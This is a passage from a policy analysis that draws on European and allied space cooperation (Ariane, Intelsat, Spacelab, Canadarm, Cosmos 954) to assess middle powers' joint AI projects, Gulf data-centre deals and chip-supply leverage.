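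European ministers met on 31 July 1973, two weeks before an American deadline for Spacelab. The Belgian chairman, Charles Hanin, suspended the meeting and asked each delegation privately for the most it could pay. Italy could not commit itself, so the ministers listed the shortfall under "Italy and others" and signed at five in the morning.

| Project | France | West Germany | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
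| Ariane | 62.5% | about 18.5% | about 2.5% |
| Spacelab | 10% | 52.55% | 6.3% |
| Marots | 15% | 20% | 56% |

Smaller countries made up the rest, along with the money hoped for from Italy. Members had to join the science program but could choose which other projects to join and how much to pay. Britain, which still saw little use for a European launcher, could therefore pay a token amount towards one but could not delay it.

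The members kept the principle of fair return for Ariane, under which a country's firms get contracts in proportion to what it pays, according to Space Daily's *Thirty five years of Ariane*. But a contribution no longer entitled a government to run its own piece of the rocket. The new European Space Agency (ESA) provided the money and the common framework, and CNES took charge of development. CNES also had experience that ELDO's headquarters never had, which CNES (2014) credits to Diamant, an earlier French rocket partly funded with military money.

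France might have been able to build Ariane alone. CNES first drew it up as a national project and estimated that it would cost only somewhat more than France was contributing to ELDO, so France could probably have afforded it. The partners added more than a third of the money, a larger group of governments with satellites to launch, and some protection against a future French government cancelling the program, as Britain had cancelled Black Arrow. Ariane is better evidence that a capable country can lead a joint project than that several weak countries can make up for each other's gaps.

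### Finding customers

The governments budgeted 2.47 billion francs in 1973 prices for Ariane's development, very roughly €2.5 billion today. The rocket first flew on 24 December 1979, and Barensky reports that development stayed on schedule and on budget.

But Europe's governments did not have enough satellites to keep the factories busy. Frédéric d'Allest, then at CNES, recalls in Via Satellite's *The Birth of Arianespace and Commercial Launch Services* (2026) that by the end of 1977 the members were deadlocked over paying for production. He calculated that Ariane needed at least two launches a year to stay reliable and competitive, and proposed a company to sell launches worldwide. A recent launch order from Intelsat, whose rules had constrained Symphonie, helped.

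The French manufacturer Aérospatiale thought the venture too risky to lead. CNES therefore took 34 percent of the new company, Arianespace, and limited each firm's liability to its share of the capital. At the Paris Air Show in 1979, 36 companies signed up on the condition that the first flight succeeded. It did, and CNES hurried to register the company in March 1980. The second flight failed two months later.

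By 1984 Ariane had half of the world market for satellite launches, according to Aviation Week's *Europe Facing Its Lowest Launch Rate In 40 Years*. The Independent's *Don't worry about one flop on the launch pad* put Ariane's share of commercial launches at around 60 percent in 1996. Barensky estimates that the early Ariane rockets earned European industry more than four times what governments had first invested, not counting the satellite business that grew up around them.

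Some of this was luck, because the United States was relying on the Shuttle and phasing out its older rockets, then stopped using the Shuttle for ordinary commercial satellites after the Challenger disaster of January 1986. But Europe could take advantage only because governments had paid for a rocket years before anyone knew that the Shuttle would disappoint. Wilson's government had been reasonable to ask who would buy launches, but its answer was wrong for about thirty years.

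### Paying for independence again

Ariane's success led European governments to spread the work more widely again. When they approved Ariane 5 in 1987, each wanted a larger share of what looked like a mature business. In December 2002, a faulty engine nozzle caused the loss of an upgraded Ariane 5. A Swedish firm had made the nozzle for a German firm, which worked for a French engine company, which supplied Arianespace. Two space agencies and another company set the specifications. Barensky calls this a return of the Europa syndrome.

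The members responded in 2003 by making one company, EADS, responsible for production. They also agreed to support Ariane with €160 million a year until 2009, because the commercial market had collapsed. The rocket then became very reliable, but it never again went long without public support.

SpaceX's partly reusable Falcon 9 overtook Europe's Ariane in 2017. Europe had studied reusable rockets since the late 1980s, but one program to develop the technology stalled over how to divide resources among the members, and Europe had too few satellites of its own to make frequent launches profitable. In 2022 SpaceX launched 61 Falcons, while Arianespace flew six missions.

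The replacement, Ariane 6, was meant to be cheaper but arrived years late. Ariane 5 made its last flight in July 2023 and Ariane 6 first flew in July 2024, so for a year Europe could not launch large payloads on its own. Soyuz was no longer available by then, and Europe's small Vega C rocket had been grounded since a failure in December 2022.

Besides the satellites that had lost their Soyuz launches, ESA moved its Hera asteroid probe from Ariane 6 to Falcon 9. Josef Aschbacher, the head of ESA, called the situation an "acute launcher crisis". The damage was limited because the United States was willing to sell launches, but Ariane was supposed to end Europe's dependence on American rockets. In November 2023 governments agreed to support Ariane 6 with up to €340 million a year.

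Some of them are now also paying for their own rockets. Ars Technica's *There's a lot of big talk about sovereign launch* (2026) lists Australia, Canada, Germany and Spain among the countries funding domestic launch companies, and links the trend to strained relations with the Trump administration. Germany and Spain have helped pay for Ariane since 1973. Competition between several small rockets may produce a cheaper design than again dividing the work on one large rocket among the members. But it could also leave Europe with several launchers that each fly too rarely, the problem d'Allest identified in 1977.

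Buying American launches while promoting European ones has caused friction too. President Macron hosted a European Space Summit in Paris on 9 and 10 September 2026. The trade publication SatNews reports that SpaceX, Blue Origin and two smaller American companies pulled out six days before it began, after the White House intervened. American officials objected to a draft EU space law, which they said would burden foreign satellite operators, and to IRIS², a planned European satellite network for secure communications. They complained that Europe wanted to protect its own companies while keeping access to American customers. European officials replied that they needed control over critical communications.

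No launch was cancelled, so this pressure was much milder than the conditions on Symphonie. But it suggests that a partly independent customer can still expect trouble from its supplier when it tries to become more independent.

### Joint AI projects and Ariane's conditions

Ariane had a lead country with technical authority, a deal that gave reluctant members something they wanted, and paying customers outside government. Europe's current joint AI projects have some of these advantages, but none clearly has all three.

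The largest is the EU's plan for AI gigafactories, very large data centres for training and running models. The EU called for bids on 30 July (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026). The EU and member states aim to provide over €10 billion and hope this will attract another €20 billion from private investors (Telecompaper, *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*). When bidding opened, only about €1 billion of the total was committed (Stan, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, 2026).

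EuroHPC, through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers together, is running the tender. It has a good record at such work. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) places its JUPITER machine in Germany among the world's ten most powerful, and a second machine of that class, Alice Recoque, is due in 2027.

ELDO's central weakness matters less for gigafactories. A rocket fails if one stage fails, whereas a data centre in one country can work even if another is late. Governments can therefore divide gigafactories among themselves more safely than they divided the Europa rocket. But training a single model is much harder across distant data centres than at one large site, so spreading the money suits many medium-sized users better than a lab trying to reach the frontier. The EU raised the number of sites to seven after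 strong interest from bidders, which is good politics but may repeat the mistake of Ariane 5.

Another difference is that Europe could keep building Ariane without American consent, because the rocket's main engines were European. Stan notes that the gigafactories' chips will still be American. JUPITER runs on Nvidia's chips, and Alice Recoque will use accelerators from AMD, another American company. The EU would control who uses the machines, but would need the US government's permission to replace or expand them.

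Private investors are supposed to provide two-thirds of the money, so the gigafactories will need paying customers, as Ariane did. Intelsat placed an order with Ariane before the rocket had flown. A gigafactory would have similar early demand if a large developer or several industrial companies booked much of its capacity in advance. Otherwise governments may become the main customers, as they did for Japan's H-II.

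The European Future AI Initiative, the seven-country research effort announced in December, is the closest thing to a joint frontier-model project. It puts the work in one laboratory, a better start than ELDO had. But its founders must still decide who can settle a technical dispute when seven governments want work for their own researchers. Its initial funding of just over €1 billion is less than half what Ariane's development cost in today's money, and frontier AI is far more expensive to keep up with than rockets were.

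That difference in cost makes Ariane's most important condition, a leader that pays most of the bill, the hardest to copy. France could pay 62.5 percent, so it could insist on being in charge. The same share of Leicht's $500 billion "Moonshot" would be over $310 billion, more than any middle power is likely to pay for a project it must share. Leicht would give the project's founders the authority that ELDO's staff lacked, but they would still depend on several large contributors, any of which could decide to end its funding, as Britain did in 1968.

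A package deal could help hold such a group together. One country might host the lab while others got data centres, chip research or a leading role in industrial AI, and each would pay most towards the project it wanted most. Europe's governments are already negotiating most of these projects, but separately.

A lead country would be much easier to find for a joint model that trails the frontier. France's share of Ariane's development was worth about €1.6 billion in today's money, and South Korea plans to spend more than that on its own frontier program. Customers would be harder to find than they were for Ariane, because satellite owners in 1980 had few other ways to reach orbit, whereas a company that wants a fairly good AI model can download one free.

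## Whether contributions and votes gave partners influence

Allies paid a smaller share of the costs of US-led space ventures than France did of Ariane's costs, but they still hoped for some influence in return. Intelsat gave them votes, and the Space Shuttle program gave them parts to build. The Gulf states are now offering land, electricity and money in a similar bargain over AI, and the countries that dominate parts of the chip supply chain could attempt one too.

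### How the votes in Intelsat worked

Intelsat's members owned its satellites jointly. Under the interim agreement of August 1964, each member paid a fixed share, or quota, of an estimated cost of $200 million and held a matching share of the votes. Forethought explains that the quotas were based on forecasts of international telephone traffic, but that very long domestic calls counted too. This helped the United States, which could include calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

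The American quota was 61 percent, according to the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966). Forethought gives 60.1 percent, but the listed quotas add up to 100 only with 61. Britain had 8.4 percent, France and West Germany 6.1 each, Canada 3.75, Australia 2.75 and Japan 2. Twelve smaller European members shared the remaining 9.9 percent.

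Comsat cast the American votes and also managed the system for all the members. It could pass ordinary decisions alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision, including budgets, launches and large contracts, needed at least 12.5 points more than the largest member's votes, which meant a total of 73.5. If members still disagreed after 60 days, the margin fell to 8.5 points for some decisions about the first global system.

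| Members in favour | Votes | Enough at first (73.5)? | Enough after 60 days (69.5)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 61.0 | No | No |
| United States and Britain | 69.4 | No | No |
| United States, Canada, Australia and Japan | 69.5 | No | Yes |
| United States, Britain and France | 75.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Everyone except the United States | 39.0 | No | No |

The Europeans negotiated as a bloc, and the United States insisted on bringing in Canada, Australia and Japan as a counterweight. Those three had exactly the votes the United States needed to override a united Europe. Europe could therefore delay the first satellites by two months but not stop them. It had a lasting veto only over later generations of satellites, and it could never pass anything that Comsat opposed.

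New members could take up to 17 percent of the votes, which would reduce everyone else's share proportionally. At that limit, the United States would still have held a majority of about 50.6 percent. Canada, Australia and Japan together would have held only about 7.1 percent, so the United States would have needed the support of one more member in addition to those three.

Forethought notes that members made most decisions unanimously. Comsat may have compromised to keep its partners happy, or the partners may have seen little point in forcing votes they would lose.

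### Where Intelsat's money went

Intelsat's contracts are a better guide to who benefited. The agreement required managers to choose the best equipment at the best price. They had to divide work in proportion to members' quotas only when bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery time. European bids seldom matched American ones because American firms could draw on years of NASA research.

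By 1972 the United States supplied 52 percent of Intelsat's capital and received 92 percent of its spending. The other members supplied the remaining 48 percent and received 8 percent of the spending. If spending roughly equalled contributions, their industries received about 17 cents in contracts for each dollar their countries paid in.

The partners also got satellite service, a return on their capital, and royalty-free use of inventions made under Intelsat contracts. The royalty-free use applied only to Intelsat's own satellites and excluded launchers, so a European company could not use the inventions in a competing satellite on the same terms.

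Members did win one argument about research spending. Comsat had preferred to do research in its own laboratories, but under pressure from the other members it raised the share of research it contracted out from 13 percent in 1968 to 50 percent by 1972. Most of the new contracts evidently still went to American companies.

### What the partners won in 1971

The promised talks on permanent terms gave Europe a chance to seek more influence, and American officials worried that partners who felt powerless would set up rival systems. The permanent agreement opened for signature in August 1971 and took effect in February 1973.

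The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) limited any member to 40 percent of the votes on the new Board of Governors and shared the excess equally among the others. A substantive decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three of the roughly twenty governors, however few votes they had. The United States could therefore no longer block a decision without three other governors on its side.

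Members could also set up regional systems outside Intelsat, but they had to consult its Assembly, where each country had one vote, about technical compatibility and "significant economic harm" to the global system. The Assembly could only make recommendations, and the agreement set no penalty for ignoring them. Satellites used purely for national security were exempt.

These were real gains in influence, but the United States kept two advantages. First, Comsat remained in charge of day-to-day management under a contract that ran until February 1979. According to COMSAT (1974), its duties included placing all satellite contracts and arranging launches, and Intelsat paid Comsat's costs plus an annual fee. Second, the United States had the rockets. Although Intelsat could not enforce its recommendations, the United States could refuse to launch a satellite that failed to win approval, so the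 members' new right was hard to use without a launcher. Europe's regional operator, Eutelsat, put its first satellite into orbit in 1983 on an Ariane rocket.

### The launch guarantee and the Shuttle

While the Intelsat talks continued, the United States asked Europe to help pay for NASA's next generation of spacecraft. In October 1969 NASA's administrator, Thomas Paine, began touring European capitals to present plans for a space station, a reusable shuttle, a nuclear rocket stage and a "tug" to move satellites from the shuttle to higher orbits. *European Participation in the Post-Apollo Program, 1969–1970* describes the talks as NASA's biggest attempt in its first decades to involve foreigners in its core technology.

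NASA expected the program to cost $10 billion over ten years and invited Europe to contribute about $1 billion, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Intelligence Note SAN-1 Prepared by the Bureau of Intelligence and Research*. Europe would have to spend roughly the same amount on its own launcher and could not afford both. Paine hoped Europe would give up the launcher. European ministers wanted to know who would then launch their satellites, and asked for a guarantee.

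Washington offered launch terms in October 1970 as a reward for substantial European participation, then narrowed them four months later. Comsat's president, Joseph Charyk, objected to the first version in December. In January, Under Secretary of State U. Alexis Johnson told Charyk in *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)* that Washington would now require a two-thirds vote in favour. Johnson acknowledged in a covering memorandum that he had used language Comsat had apparently supplied the day before.

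Johnson acknowledged that, under the change, a satellite that both Europe and the United States supported would very probably get two-thirds of the votes, but that there was "only the remotest possibility" of this if Washington opposed it. The guarantee that Europe received in February 1971 was therefore least useful in a disagreement with the United States, which was Europe's main worry. Johnson did offer to tell the Europeans in advance which of their planned satellites Washington would support.

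In September 1971 the State Department let Europe buy launches on the narrower terms whether or not it helped with the Shuttle. European officials welcomed this, but it meant that contributing to the Shuttle would no longer get Europe better launch terms. The decision also did not settle which satellites would qualify. The United States objected to a regional system that would carry more than television to North Africa and the eastern Mediterranean, because it might take too much business from Intelsat.

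By then some American officials wanted less European involvement. Clay Whitehead, who directed telecommunications policy at the White House, complained that Europe would get American know-how at "10 cents on the dollar". In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rogers to President Nixon*, Rogers expressed growing concern about these attitudes and reminded Nixon that the invitation to Europe had gone out in his name.

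Nixon approved the Shuttle in January 1972 without a European commitment. In June the White House ruled out a European space tug and discouraged Europe from building parts of the Shuttle, which left Europe with a laboratory that would fly in the cargo bay. Its estimated cost was $250 million, a quarter of the original European share. *Information Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State for European Affairs (Stoessel)* reported that British interest had faded as the work became smaller and less advanced. West Germany still wanted to take part.

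### What Spacelab bought

The laboratory became Spacelab. It appealed strongly to NASA because Europe could build it separately, with only a few connections to the Shuttle, and so would learn little about the Shuttle itself. *European Participation in the Post-Apollo Program, 1972* describes the outcome as a victory for "clean technological interfaces".

Under the 1973 agreement, Europe gave NASA the first Spacelab for free. In return, Europe got an equal share of the first mission, and NASA promised to buy a second laboratory and not to develop a substitute. The first mission flew in November 1983 with the West German physicist Ulf Merbold, the first person from outside the United States to fly on the Shuttle.

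After that, Spacelab belonged to NASA, and European governments had to pay for missions of their own, as West Germany did in 1985. NASA never ordered a third laboratory, which disappointed companies that had hoped for a production line. The companies did learn how to build a crewed laboratory, and they used that experience for Columbus, the European module that joined the International Space Station in 2008.

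Spacelab was a reasonable way for Europe to learn a skill, but it gave Europe almost no influence over the Shuttle's schedule, prices or design, because Europe had nothing left to withhold once it had delivered the laboratory.

### Canada's robotic arm

Canada made a smaller contribution and arguably got a better bargain. In 1975 it agreed to develop a robotic arm for the Shuttle and to pay for the first one, which cost about C$108 million. The arm first flew in November 1981. It could lift satellites out of the cargo bay and catch them for repair, and it later helped assemble the Space Station.

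NASA bought four more arms from Canada, and the Canadian government says the technology led to nearly C$700 million in exports. NASA also invited Canada to send astronauts. Marc Garneau flew in October 1984, and other Canadians followed. Unlike Spacelab, the arms needed regular maintenance and improvement for thirty years, so NASA had a continuing reason to keep Canada satisfied.

Canada's arm was indispensable for many missions, but an American company could have built one if NASA had been willing to pay and wait. Canada's influence therefore came from being a good supplier that would have been expensive and slow to replace, and it fell well short of a veto.

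This influence also did not extend to other subjects. Canadian robotic arms were already flying on the Shuttle when NASA declined to launch RADARSAT-2 for free in the late 1990s, and Canada still faced delays over American export licences. On the Space Station, Canada received 2.3 percent of the research resources outside the Russian section in return for its second arm, but NASA usually makes the final decision when the partners can't agree.

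Canada is building Canadarm3, a robotic arm for Gateway, a planned station near the Moon. The agreement to supply the arm also gave Canada a seat on a flight around the Moon. In May 2025 the White House proposed cancelling Gateway. Canada had no control over whether the project continued, even though its contribution was essential.

### Data centres in the Gulf

The UAE has made the clearest attempt to buy a place in frontier AI. In May 2025 it agreed with the United States on a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes the campus as the largest such site outside the United States. The Emirati company G42 would pay for the buildings. OpenAI and Oracle would operate the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, according to ComSoc Techblog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center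 for Stargate UAE* (2025).

In exchange for the chips, the UAE offered land, electricity and, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, investment in the company's American data centres. G42 had already removed Huawei equipment and sold Chinese holdings to reassure Washington. The National's *UAE secures Nvidia GPUs* (2025) reports that Emirati officials also guaranteed that American technology would not reach unauthorised users.

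These concessions produced export licences. In September 2025 Microsoft got permission to ship newer Nvidia chips to the UAE, equivalent in computing power to 60,400 A100s. Two months later the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each for G42 and Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN. Middle East AI News' *US approves up to 70,000 advanced AI chips for G42, HUMAIN* notes that both approvals came with strict conditions. The approvals were permissions to buy, so they do not show how many chips arrived.

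The campus has been slower. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, updated on 18 November 2026, records no computing power in operation there, although it expected 200 megawatts, or 4 percent of the planned five gigawatts, in December. That month G42's data-centre company announced that the first two buildings were finished and that it was starting to commission them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. *OpenAI Stargate UAE* also cites reports that the export agreements allow 100,000 advanced chips a year.

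Hosting has also made the UAE a target. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres there, and a month later Iran's armed forces named Stargate in a video. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that planners now want to spread the later stages over smaller, better protected sites. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the plan.

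The UAE has access to good models. Microsoft uses its chips there to serve models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft itself, according to The Nightly's *Nvidia stock climbs as US approves chip sale to the UAE*. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Abu Dhabi's government, energy companies and investment funds. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, adds that funds in the region were reportedly discussing whether to join a $20–30 billion financing round. In Saudi Arabia, HUMAIN and Elon Musk's xAI announced in late 2025 that they would build a large data centre together and offer xAI's Grok models across the country.

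But many countries that host no large American data centre can buy the same models. A more useful test is whether the Gulf states kept access when others lost it. They did not during the Anthropic shutdown of June 2026, when, as Woodward and Rogoyski note, customers in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy. The test is incomplete, since the Abu Dhabi campus was not yet running and the directive may have been aimed partly at Anthropic. Still, the published terms of the Gulf deals contain no promise that a model will stay available if Washington objects. The UAE has so far obtained chips, construction and commercial goodwill without a guarantee of access, which is still more than it could have had under the 2025 caps on chip exports.

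### Chokepoints in the chip supply chain

The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan supply things that are harder to replace than land and electricity. The AI chip industry relies on machines from the Dutch company ASML and factories run by Taiwan's TSMC. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the fast memory in AI chips, and Japanese companies make most of the light-sensitive chemicals used to print the chips.

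Examples of any of the four using such a position to secure access to a frontier model are hard to find. The published accounts of how Anthropic's models returned after the June shutdown include no threat from an ally. Washington arranged access to Mythos for some Japanese banks, but that is hardly evidence of a bargain over chemicals. A private threat might leave no trace, so the lack of public examples doesn't prove that nobody has tried.

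Governments have used these chokepoints for other purposes. After American pressure, the Netherlands and Japan restricted sales of chip-making equipment to China in 2023, which mainly supported Washington's policy. In January 2026 Taiwan obtained lower American tariffs, and its companies promised to invest $250 billion in the United States. Chip-making can therefore win concessions, but some of that investment will pay for factories that make the United States less dependent on Taiwan.

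Timing also makes a threat awkward. The US government can have a model switched off within hours. A ban on new ASML machines would leave every installed machine running and might not reduce the supply of AI chips for a year or more. ASML could act faster by withdrawing the engineers who maintain its machines, but most of its best machines are in Taiwan and South Korea, so the Netherlands would hurt other middle powers first. Cutting off memory or finished chips would reach American companies sooner, but would stop some of South Korea's or Taiwan's most valuable exports.

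The United States also has ways to respond. ASML's most advanced machines use light sources made in California, and both Taiwan and South Korea rely on American military protection. These chokepoints are probably more useful for negotiating a written guarantee before a crisis than for reversing a cutoff.

### When a contribution became leverage

Money alone gave partners little influence in space programs. Comsat raised $200 million from American investors, the whole estimated cost of the first Intelsat system, and Nixon approved the Shuttle without Europe's billion-dollar contribution. But the United States could not operate international satellite links alone. A link to France needed a ground station there and the French government's consent. This continuing need for partners, together with the possibility of a rival system, best explains why the United States accepted a smaller vote in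 Intelsat in 1971.

The promise to renegotiate also mattered, because it let the partners wait until their position improved. Otherwise, they would have had to persuade the United States to reopen an agreement that suited it. A middle power that signs an AI agreement now should be more cautious about waiting, because its bargaining position may get worse.

Partners also did better when they supplied something repeatedly. NASA needed Canada for as long as the robotic arms flew, but it needed Europe for Spacelab only until delivery. The UAE is somewhere in between. Its two finished buildings give it little to bargain with, because a threat to tear them down would not be credible, but American companies still want the remaining 96 percent of the campus. The UAE could make each new stage depend on a written guarantee of access that covers what happens if the US government restricts a model. This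 would work only while those companies are short of places to build. If power and permits become easier to get in the United States, the later stages will be worth less to them, just as Europe's contribution was worth less to NASA once it could build the Shuttle without it.

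## How dependence shaped safety norms

A state that controls launches, chips or AI models can make its customers follow rules in exchange for access. This could spread good safety standards, because every customer would adopt a careful supplier's practices, but countries that need the technology might also keep quiet about its dangers. In the history of space programs, supplier states wrote conditions into many of their agreements, and countries without launchers sometimes demanded stricter rules from the superpowers whose satellites passed overhead.

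### Conditions that came with American technology

When Japan received Delta rocket technology in 1969, it promised to use it peacefully and not to pass it on without American consent. In notes that JAXA reproduces, Japan also promised to use communications satellites built or launched with American help in keeping with Intelsat's arrangements "as they exist or evolve". This committed Japan to rules that Intelsat's members were still negotiating. Each application for an American export licence also had to include a Japanese government statement on whether the item was for a government agency or one of its contractors, so officials in Washington could see where the technology went.

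The promise of peaceful use comes closest to a safety norm, since a similar rocket can carry a warhead. But it required little new from Japan, whose parliament had already resolved that May to limit space development to peaceful purposes. None of the promises covered where spent rocket stages would fall, or who would pay if a launch hurt someone.

In April 1987, the United States, Canada, Japan and four European allies announced the Missile Technology Control Regime, a shared policy of restricting exports of rockets that could deliver warheads. It later got in the way of India's engine purchase from Russia. Members apply common guidelines through their own export laws rather than under a treaty. They are supposed to refuse almost all exports of complete rockets that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, which most satellite launchers can do. By their own terms, the guidelines are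 not meant to hinder space programs that could not contribute to weapons of mass destruction, but nearly any launcher could, so each supplier decides for itself which programs to trust.

The Missile Technology Control Regime gives the public some protection, because people in many countries are safer if fewer governments have long-range missiles. It also protects the military lead of members that already have such missiles, because it doesn't limit their arsenals. The regime spread to countries whose own programs it had obstructed. Brazil joined in 1995, South Korea in 2001 and India in 2016, and all three now restrict exports to others. Membership promised them easier trade in space technology, which makes this the best example of dependence spreading a norm. India, at least, gave up little by joining, because it already had its own launchers.

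The United States also wants safeguards agreements before satellites with sensitive American parts fly from another country's launch site. *Drafting Legislation to Regulate Commercial Remote Sensing Satellites* (Mann, 2006) describes one with Russia and Kazakhstan, under which American defence staff supervise launches at Baikonur and the two host countries give up customs inspections of the satellites. Canada's RADARSAT-2 counted as an American spacecraft under the agreement because it contained four modules that needed US export permits. In this case, American control spared Canada from having to negotiate with Russia and Kazakhstan itself.

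Brazil found such an agreement much harder to accept. Its launch site at Alcântara is close to the equator and could attract foreign customers, but most commercial satellites contain American parts. A safeguards agreement signed in 2000 would have let the United States control access to areas of the base and forbidden Brazil to spend its launch income on developing rockets. The access controls would have protected American technology from theft, but the spending ban would also have held back a possible competitor. Brazil's Congress never approved the agreement. A new one with a narrower spending ban took effect in 2019.

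### Canada's remote-sensing law

Canada's 2005 law on imaging satellites is a well-documented case of a customer writing its supplier's concerns into legislation. In June 1999, while a Canadian company was preparing to build RADARSAT-2, the government announced a policy on who could see the satellite's images. The government reserved the right to approve each satellite system, to interrupt normal service in a crisis ("shutter control") and to put its own requests first.

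A year later Canada and the United States agreed to control commercial remote sensing satellites "in a comparable manner" to protect shared security and foreign-policy interests. The agreement was published in the Government of Canada's *Operation of Commercial Remote Sensing Satellite Systems* (2000). Canada promised to keep its policy in place until Parliament turned it into law, and to apply confidential limits to RADARSAT-2. A witness told a parliamentary committee that the agreement's confidential annex might give Washington secret priority over the images. The committee read the annex in private and, according to Mann, who worked on the law for the Canadian government, found only technical limits.

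Mann also gives Canadian reasons for the law. If a Canadian company buys a satellite's launch, Canada can be liable under the space treaties for damage the satellite causes, so it wanted some control over what such companies did. Canada had announced its policy before signing the agreement. American pressure probably influenced the details and made the plan hard to drop, but Canada might well have passed some law anyway.

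Canada's *Remote Sensing Space Systems Act* (2005) requires the foreign minister to consider national security, defence, the safety of Canadian forces and foreign relations before granting a licence. It also forbids the minister to grant one without an approved plan for disposing of the satellite, which must protect the environment, public health and people's safety. Neither the 1999 policy nor the published part of the 2000 agreement mentions a disposal plan. American law also had a disposal requirement, so the promise of comparable control may have encouraged Canada to adopt one, but Washington had not made it an explicit condition.

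American export rules affected the Canadian Space Agency more directly. It had to keep certain employees away from some parts of RADARSAT-2, and from meetings about them, because of where they were born. This applied even to Canadian citizens with high security clearances. The export-control directive of June 2026 similarly covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

| Rule | Did it protect the public? | US security? | US trade? |
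|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's promise of peaceful use, 1969 | Yes, by discouraging missiles | Yes | No |
| Japan's promise not to re-export, 1969 | Indirectly | Yes | Yes |
| Japan's promise to respect Intelsat, 1969 | No | No | Yes |
| Missile Technology Control Regime, 1987 | Partly | Yes | Sometimes |
| Safeguards agreements for launch sites | Very little | Yes | Yes |
| Canada's control of satellite images, 2005 | Very little | Yes | Possibly |
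| Canada's disposal plans, 2005 | Yes | No | No |

### Cosmos 954 and the limits of liability

Canada had already experienced another country's failure to dispose of a satellite safely. Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite powered by a small nuclear reactor, tracked American and allied ships by radar. It began to behave erratically within weeks of its launch in September 1977. According to *United Nations Deliberations on the Use of Nuclear Power Sources in Space* (Bennett, Sholtis and Rashkow, 1989), it was clear by early January that the Soviet Union had lost control of it. The satellite broke up over northern Canada on 24 January 1978.

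Moscow had told Washington the day before that the satellite would probably come down. It gave Canada no warning, according to the Canadian statement of claim in JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981). The Soviet ambassador explained afterwards that any surviving pieces might have landed near the Aleutian Islands, off Alaska. Canada sent urgent questions about the reactor that same day but got no real answers until 21 March.

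Canadian teams, with American help, searched for debris until October. All but two of the fragments they recovered were radioactive, some of them lethally. Later Canadian studies found that the remaining risk to people and wildlife was insignificant.

The search cost the Canadian government almost C$14 million, of which it claimed C$6,041,174.70. Schwartz and Berlin (1982), in *After the Fall*, explain that Canada asked only for its extra costs and left out staff and equipment it would have paid for anyway. It also claimed no interest and none of the roughly $3 million that the American help had cost. After three rounds of talks in 1980, the Soviet Union agreed in April 1981 to pay C$3 million, about half of the claim and a little over a fifth of what Canada had spent. The Soviet Union did not expressly admit liability in the settlement.

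Under the Liability Convention of 1972, Canada did not have to prove that anyone was careless, because a launching state is absolutely liable for damage on the ground. But the convention defines damage as death, injury, harm to health, and loss of or damage to property, and most of Canada's costs came from finding fragments in almost empty country before they could hurt anyone. Canada argued that debris which made land unfit for use was damage to property. It also argued that the satellite had violated its sovereignty merely by entering, a claim that Schwartz and Berlin consider extremely weak. Since the two governments settled without a ruling, the next country in this position could not be sure that the convention covers a precautionary search.

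If talks fail, the victim can ask for a claims commission, but the commission's decision is only a recommendation unless both sides have agreed to be bound. Canada had wanted something stronger, but according to a 1971 United Nations report, it stopped pressing its own amendment after other governments added a paragraph noting that states could choose to accept binding decisions. Canada still abstained when the General Assembly approved the convention, as did Japan, Sweden and Iran, largely because they thought it did too little for victims. The voluntary option was a weak substitute. Austria, for example, agreed in 1980 to be bound, but only towards states that had done the same, according to the entry *Convention on International Liability for Damage caused by Space Objects* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database.

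Canada bought its launches from the United States, so it could press a claim against the Soviet Union without risking its access to launches. The claim is therefore better evidence of what a country without a launcher could get from a superpower than of how a customer treats its supplier.

### Canada's campaign for rules on space reactors

Canada also wanted to prevent another accident. In February 1978, while the search was still under way, it proposed that a group of experts at the United Nations study the safety of nuclear power in space. Eight countries joined in drafting the plan. Some Eastern bloc delegations complained of a media campaign, but by June the Soviet Union had accepted the study. It also agreed that a launching state should warn others if a satellite with a reactor was failing and might fall.

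The negotiations took fourteen years. The UN's space committee decides by consensus, so any of its members (53 by the end of the talks) could hold up a decision. In 1981 the experts reported that states could use nuclear power safely in space if they met all the necessary safety requirements. Canada had helped write the report but was dissatisfied with it, and brought new proposals to the committee's legal talks the same year. In *A Technical Review of the U.N. Principles*, Bennett (1995) accuses Canada of breaking a consensus it had helped to reach, though as a former US official he is not a neutral judge. The committee approved principles on warnings and assistance in 1986 and agreed on safe use in 1990.

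The United States was now the main obstacle. Its technical experts thought the principle on safe use was inaccurate and partly unworkable, and in 1991 Washington insisted on revising it. Jasentuliyana (1993), in *An Assessment of the United Nations Principles*, reports critics' claim that the aim was to protect American work on nuclear power for missile defence. The other delegations would not rewrite the principle, but they made other concessions. The final text excludes nuclear propulsion and new kinds of power source, limits "foreseeable" accidents to credible ones, and calls for the committee to reopen the principles within two years.

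The General Assembly adopted the Principles Relevant to the Use of Nuclear Power Sources in Outer Space without a vote in December 1992. Terekhov (1993), a UN legal officer, writes in *Review and Revision of the Principles* that Canada "played the leading role" throughout. Under the principles, states should use nuclear power only on missions that could not reasonably do without it, publish a safety assessment before each launch, and warn others if radioactive material may fall. Compensation should include the cost of search, recovery and clean-up, even where a third country did the work. Canada had struggled to recover these costs from the Soviet Union.

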